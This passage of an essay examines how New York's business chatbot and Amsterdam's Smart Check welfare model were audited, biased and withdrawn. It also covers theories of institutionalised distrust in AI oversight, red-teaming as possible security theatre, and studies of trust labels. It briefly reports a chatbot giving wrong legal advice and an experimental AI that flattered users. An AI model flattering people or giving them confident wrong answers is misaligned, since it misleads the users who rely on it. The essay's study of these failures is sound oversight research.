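The city later improved some answers, but in March 2025 it also widened the chatbot's scope to city services in general, so more people could rely on a tool with known faults. That December, the NYC Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) found that the chatbot still gave inconsistent answers to identical questions. When asked about business rubbish, it first said it had no information and then gave a detailed reply. Typing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could also change the answer. City staff had reviewed 48 questions that the chatbot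 should have answered and found that it had failed to answer 23.

The city replied that the chatbot was more than 95% accurate and that only about 2.25% of responses drew negative feedback. The auditors recalculated accuracy as a share of all questions asked and got between 84.8% and 92.7% for August 2025. Users had rated the answers to 70 of more than 2,200 questions, 50 of them negatively. The city's figure counts everyone who gave no rating as satisfied. The auditors preferred 71%, the share of ratings that were negative, but people who rate answers may be unusually annoyed, so the ratings alone can't show how many users got bad answers.

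Zohran Mamdani became mayor of New York City in January 2026. At a press conference on January 28 about a $12 billion budget gap, he called the city's chatbot "functionally unusable" and said it had cost around half a million dollars. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that a member of his transition team had seen the original articles and suggested cutting the chatbot to save money. The city had taken it down by February 4, more than 22 months after journalists first showed what was wrong with it.

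The journalism helped end the chatbot, but only once a new mayor needed to save money. The notice on the chatbot's page said that its beta test had ended and directed visitors to the city's main website. A shop owner who had stopped taking cash on the chatbot's advice would not have learned from the notice that refusing cash was illegal. *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (McDonough, 2026) reports that in August 2026 a state audit found the city had only partly carried out recommendations from 2023 about how government should use AI.

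### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam dropped its system much sooner after finding serious faults. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to select which welfare applications to send to fraud investigators. The city wanted to avoid repeating a national scandal in which the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud.

Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes how the city brought in critics early. In autumn 2021 it presented the plan to its Participation Council, a 15-member body that represents welfare recipients and includes some of them. The city dropped several variables, including age, in response to the council's comments. In March 2022 the council asked the city to abandon the experiment, arguing that it was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.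 The city continued, with the approval of the consulting firm Deloitte and its own data protection officer.

The developers first ran the model on applications from the previous year, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants:

| Per 1,000 applicants | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
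|---|---|---|
| Flagged for investigation | 346 | 530 |
| Wrongly flagged | 137 | 177 |
| Wrong flags as a share of all flags | 40% | 33% |

The model looks biased against non-Dutch people in the second row and against Dutch people in the third. This disagreement between measures resembles the dispute over COMPAS, and it affects what counts as a repair. The city chose to equalise the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. If it had done so solely by removing 40 wrong flags per 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, the share of their flags that were wrong would have fallen from 33% to 28%, and the gap in the third row would have nearly doubled.

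The developers changed how much weight the model gave to different past cases in its training. On the earlier applications, people with non-Western nationalities had been almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with Western nationalities, and after the change the two groups were about equally likely to be. But the developers had not tried to correct other biases, and the gap between parents and other applicants grew. In its entry on Overheid.nl, a Dutch government website, the city wrote that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

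Then the city tried Smart Check on nearly 1,600 live applications in the summer of 2023. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch people were more likely than non-Dutch people, reversing the original pattern. The model also flagged more people for investigation than the old process had, and was hardly any better at choosing them. Accounts differ on whether caseworkers screened the same applications during the pilot, so the comparison with humans is rough.

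Nobody has fully explained why the bias reversed. The pilot was small, so some of the reversal may be due to chance. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, compared with a small minority of real applications. That may explain why the model flagged too many people, but not why it flagged the wrong ones. The repaired model had passed its retest on old applications but failed on new ones. A small pilot limits how many people such discrimination affects, which matters because, as researcher Hilde Weerts notes in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, people can only really establish discrimination after it has occurred.

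Some of the team wanted another year to refine the model, but in late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project. It had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The city gave journalists several versions of the model and ran the journalists' tests on data that privacy law prevented it from sharing. Outsiders could therefore check much of the city's account of what had gone wrong.

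| | New York | Amsterdam |
|---|---|---|
| Who found the faults | Journalists, users and later auditors | Mostly the city's own tests, after warnings from critics |
| Repair | Better answers to some questions, and disclaimers | Reweighted training data |
| Retest | Internal reports that auditors found unreliable | A live pilot that revealed new biases |
| Time from finding to withdrawal | Over 22 months | About three months after the pilot |

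Stopping was easier for Amsterdam than for New York. Smart Check was still a pilot, few people had grown used to it, and the city had made fairness a condition of continuing before it saw the results. New York's mayor had launched his chatbot with much fanfare.

Amsterdam's decision also left a known bias in place. The city went back to having caseworkers choose whom to investigate, although its own analysis had found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch people more often than others. It promised a report on human bias in the process but has postponed it several times. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, said that her group had always considered the old process discriminatory.

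### Trust that rests on organised distrust

Groot Wassink later told the city council that if he had continued with a biased model, other parties would rightly have criticised him. In New York, an election brought the change. In both cities, arrangements designed by people who didn't trust politicians helped end a bad system.

Elections, independent courts and the separation of powers all assume that officials may be incompetent or dishonest. The Polish sociologist Piotr Sztompka thinks such safeguards help to explain why people trust democratic governments at all. They let citizens risk trusting officials, much as insurance lets someone risk lending out her car. Laux (2023) draws on this idea, Sztompka's "paradox of democracy", in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*.

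Laux applies the idea to the people who supervise AI systems, either by taking part in individual decisions or by reviewing them afterwards. He proposes six principles:

- Those who use an AI system must justify it, with evidence that its human overseers can do their job.
- Auditors serve for limited periods, so that they don't come to depend on a client.
- Several people take important decisions together.
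- No single oversight body holds all the power.
- People can appeal, and can hold overseers responsible.
- The public can see how oversight works and how well it performs.

These principles can conflict. An auditor who rotates away after two years is harder to capture but has had less time to learn how the system works. Adding people doesn't always help. The draft of the EU's AI Act that Laux examined required at least two people to confirm a match made by biometric identification software before anyone acted on it. He argues that two people are almost always too few for a group to gain from combining its judgements. That is true of voting, but under this rule either person can block a match. If each accepts 10% of false matches and they judge independently, together they accept only 1%. If each also rejects 10% of true matches, together they reject 19%, which may be acceptable when the alternative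 is arresting the wrong person.

The harder problem is making sure that a safeguard works when it is needed. Laux cites research suggesting that people initially trust an AI system more when they hear that a human is supervising it, and a survey of policies that concluded that humans mostly can't do the supervising asked of them. Together, these findings describe a safeguard that raises trust even though it mostly doesn't work. Onora O'Neill argued in her 2002 Reith Lectures that too much auditing and target-setting can also damage trust, because professionals start working to satisfy the inspectors.

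People who stay suspicious may also be right. Amugongo and colleagues note that people who have experienced surveillance and discrimination may have good reason to distrust an AI system, even if it complies with every rule. The members of Amsterdam's Participation Council were in roughly this position. The city took some of their advice but overruled their main objection, and after six months they stopped taking part. Organised distrust gives people a reason to trust an institution only if their objections can sometimes stop the institution from going ahead.

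### Checks that reassure without protecting

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) examined six red-teaming exercises on models such as GPT-4 and early versions of Claude. Every exercise found harmful behaviour, and none led to a decision not to release the model. Examples of the findings were published for only three. Developers often gave few details of their repairs and had no standard way of reporting whether they worked, so outsiders found it hard to tell if the problems were gone. The researchers argue that treating red teaming as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theatre", which means precautions that make people feel safer without making them much safer.

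The release of all six models is weaker evidence than it seems, because a developer that finds and repairs a fault has no reason to cancel the release. The six were also publicised cases from the early years of such testing, not a representative sample. The lack of evidence about repairs is a more serious problem, because nobody can tell which developers repaired the faults. Feffer and colleagues also found that red teaming had revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to miss. They object to the conclusions people draw from it, and Majumdar and colleagues likewise call it only a small part of a more complete set of tools.

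They note that internal teams may never recommend blocking a release, because of their employer's interests, while external teams may recommend it but usually lack the power to make it happen. They therefore want each exercise to settle who will carry out repairs, how to judge whether the repairs worked, and who will answer for them. Settling these questions could have helped New York in April 2024.

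A weak check can do more harm than no check. Take the 1,000 tools from the earlier example, 300 of which have a serious fault, and suppose each tool has one hospital considering it. Without audits, 40% of the hospitals buy. If auditors label every tool in which they find no serious fault, hospitals buy 60% of the labeled tools and 20% of the unlabeled ones.

| | Faulty tools with a label | Faulty tools in use | Sound tools in use |
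|---|---|---|---|
| No audits | – | 120 | 280 |
| Strong audits (80% detection power) | 60 | 84 | 420 |
| Weak audits (20% detection power) | 240 | 156 | 420 |

Strong audits reduce the number of faulty tools in use by 30%, while weak audits increase it by 30%. Weak audits also bring 140 more sound tools into use, so they could do more good than harm if those tools save many lives. But patients at the 36 extra hospitals with faulty tools would have been better off without any audits.

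### What labels and warnings do to trust

The example assumes that labels change what people do, and the evidence for that is mixed. In a study by Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues (2023), with 12 interviews and a survey of 302 people, certification labels raised trust in AI and willingness to use it, in both low-stakes and high-stakes situations. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) contrasts results like this with a study by Wischnewski and colleagues that found no evidence of increased trust. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) reviews similar disagreements over older labels, such as the seals on shopping websites, and offers two explanations. People may not have recognised the label or known what it meant, or a label may raise trust only up to a point and do nothing for a system people already find trustworthy.

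The wording of a label can affect what kind of trust people feel. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, Dorsch and Deroy (2024) gave 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI in cars and then asked them about three scenarios. The word "trustworthy" made participants see the technology as easier to use and more benevolent, but it did not significantly change their judgements of the scenarios. Seeing the technology as benevolent fits Baier's account of trust, which involves relying on another's good will, but a car's software has no good will. The participants only read descriptions, so the experiment can't show how they would behave when driving.

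One might expect disclosing a fault to have a bigger effect than a seal of approval. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested this with 2,610 people and an AI system that tended to flatter its users. Some participants saw no label. Others learned only that they were dealing with an AI, that it was sycophantic, or what effects sycophancy can have.

Telling people only that the system was an AI made no detectable difference. The two stronger warnings lowered trust in the system's moral character by 0.18 and 0.16 standard deviations, and trust in its performance by 0.11. With a drop of 0.18, about 57% of people who saw no warning would trust the system's moral character more than the average person who saw the warning. The drop in performance trust was smaller than 0.15, which the researchers had set beforehand as the smallest effect they would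 find interesting. People who saw the warnings felt just as understood and cared for by the system as those who saw none, and the warnings had little effect on how much its advice swayed them.

The warnings slightly reduced trust but barely changed reliance. This is discouraging for New York's approach of keeping a faulty chatbot online with a notice. Flattery may be a special case, though, because people enjoy it, whereas they have less reason to hold on to a wrong answer about the minimum wage.

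People can also overreact to faults. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey (2015) found that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts and seen its mistakes were less willing to rely on it than people who hadn't, even when they had seen it do better than a human. A hospital whose doctors reacted this way to a published fault might go back to a worse method.

Few of these experiments measured whether trust moved closer to the system's actual reliability. To measure this, researchers would have to give people good and bad versions of a system, with and without the label, and see whether the label made them rely more on the good one and less on the bad one. If the label raises trust equally in both, it makes people more confident but no better at choosing which one to rely on.

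Published test results may help more than seals of approval. In experiments by Ming Yin, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and Hanna Wallach (2019), people's willingness to follow a model's predictions depended on both the model's stated accuracy and the accuracy they observed. A hospital might therefore find a label such as "missed 6 of 200 collapsed lungs on portable X-rays, version tested in March" more useful than a badge that says "independently audited". The hospital could compare that figure with its own radiologists' record and check whether it was still using the March version.
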